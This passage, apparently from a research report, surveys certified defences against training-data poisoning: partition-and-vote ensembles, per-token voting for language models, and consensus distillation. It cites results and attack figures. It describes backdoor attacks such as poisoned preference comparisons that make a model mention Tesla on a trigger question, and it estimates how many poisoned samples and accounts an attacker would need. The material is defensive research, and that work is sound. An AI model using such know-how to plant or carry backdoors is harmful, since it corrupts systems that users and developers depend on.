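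*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no method can do much better. The conjecture is that if a learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly, a dataset of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. Splitting the data and voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the developer uses the most data-efficient way of training. Later versions improve the certificate somewhat. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) places each part of the data in several overlapping groups.

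Levine and Feizi's results show why the amount of data per model matters. The median certificate in the table is the number of inserted or deleted images that the answers on at least half of the test images can withstand.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
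| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that each model loses by training on so little data, but not all of it on photographs. In that case, using more models weakens the certificate because the models disagree more.

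Another version of the method trained every model on all the photographs without their labels and divided only the labels among the groups. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. Feedback training is similar, since every group can start from the same pretrained language model and needs only enough ratings to adjust it. But chatbot users supply prompts as well as ratings, so the company could not safely train every model on all the other data.

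Splitting users into groups also weakens the influence of unusual feedback. If 400 people rate answers in a minority language and the company has 500 groups, most groups get one of them or none. Few models will learn anything from that feedback, so the vote will usually follow the original model.

### Cheaper versions for language models

Voting is harder for language models than for classifiers, because an answer contains many words and a change to one affects all those after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the models vote on each token before any of them continues. It distinguishes a guarantee that the text won't change from a guarantee that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. An attacker usually needs more poisoned examples to produce a particular output than to change the text, because he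 has to win votes for that output and not just take them from the leading choice.

The largest test used 500 copies of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, each trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples to change the tool the copies chose by vote. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. These figures don't show how much splitting the examples reduced accuracy, which would take a comparison with one model trained on all 50,000.

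On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all the copies at once would reduce the time but need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy, so that the copies could share the rest, made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Their test with preference data is closer to chatbot feedback, but its guarantees were much weaker. They divided Anthropic's public comparisons among 20 copies of a model and trained each copy with DPO, repeating this for three models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. With one poisoned comparison, ordinary voting guaranteed that only about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same, on average. With nine, it guaranteed the first token for between 10% and 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A better voting rule, with a run-off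 between the two leading options, raised this to between 42% and 62%.

Actual attacks achieved much less than the certificates allow. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons so that a short question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but at most 6% against the vote, although every copy had probably received some poisoned comparisons. Each copy trained for a twentieth as many steps as the single model, so part of the protection may have come from the copies learning less from their data.

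The near-constant number of poisoned samples may also help the defender here. The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model, but Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 to plant a simple backdoor by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo. If every group's model takes about 50, an attacker who faces 500 groups and can't choose which ones their accounts join would need roughly 25,000 poisoned samples to control half of them. At a cap of ten per account, the attacker would need 2,500 accounts, compared with five against a single model. This is a rough estimate, because groups with very little clean data might be easier to poison, and nobody has tested it on ratings.

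A company could avoid running hundreds of models by training one final model on the answers that the group models agree on. Narang and colleagues did this with two to four models, each trained on data from a different source. Their method combines the models' predictions at each step so that a token gets a high probability only if enough of the models support it. The company then trains a fresh copy of the original model on the combined answers, and this copy takes no more compute to run than the original.

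In one test, all four sources taught a model to recognise what a user wanted, and three of them also taught it to give bad medical advice. One rule for combining them kept the original model's prediction unless all four had changed it in the same direction. Under this rule, at most 5% of the final model's medical answers were bad, and the model kept nearly all of the useful skill. When only three of the four had to agree, 45% of the medical answers were bad.

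Requiring unanimity wouldn't work with hundreds of groups, because a single poisoned group could block the model from learning anything new. The company would instead need to require agreement from more groups than an attacker could reach. Narang and colleagues warn that one person posing as several sources can fake the agreement their method relies on, and they have not tested the method on feedback or reinforcement learning.

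The method that uses less compute, training a final model on the vote's answers, also loses the certificate. The vote can guarantee that one answer won't change if its lead is large enough, but the final model learns from thousands of answers, and an attacker may be able to change those with narrow leads. No published proof limits how much those changes could affect the final model.
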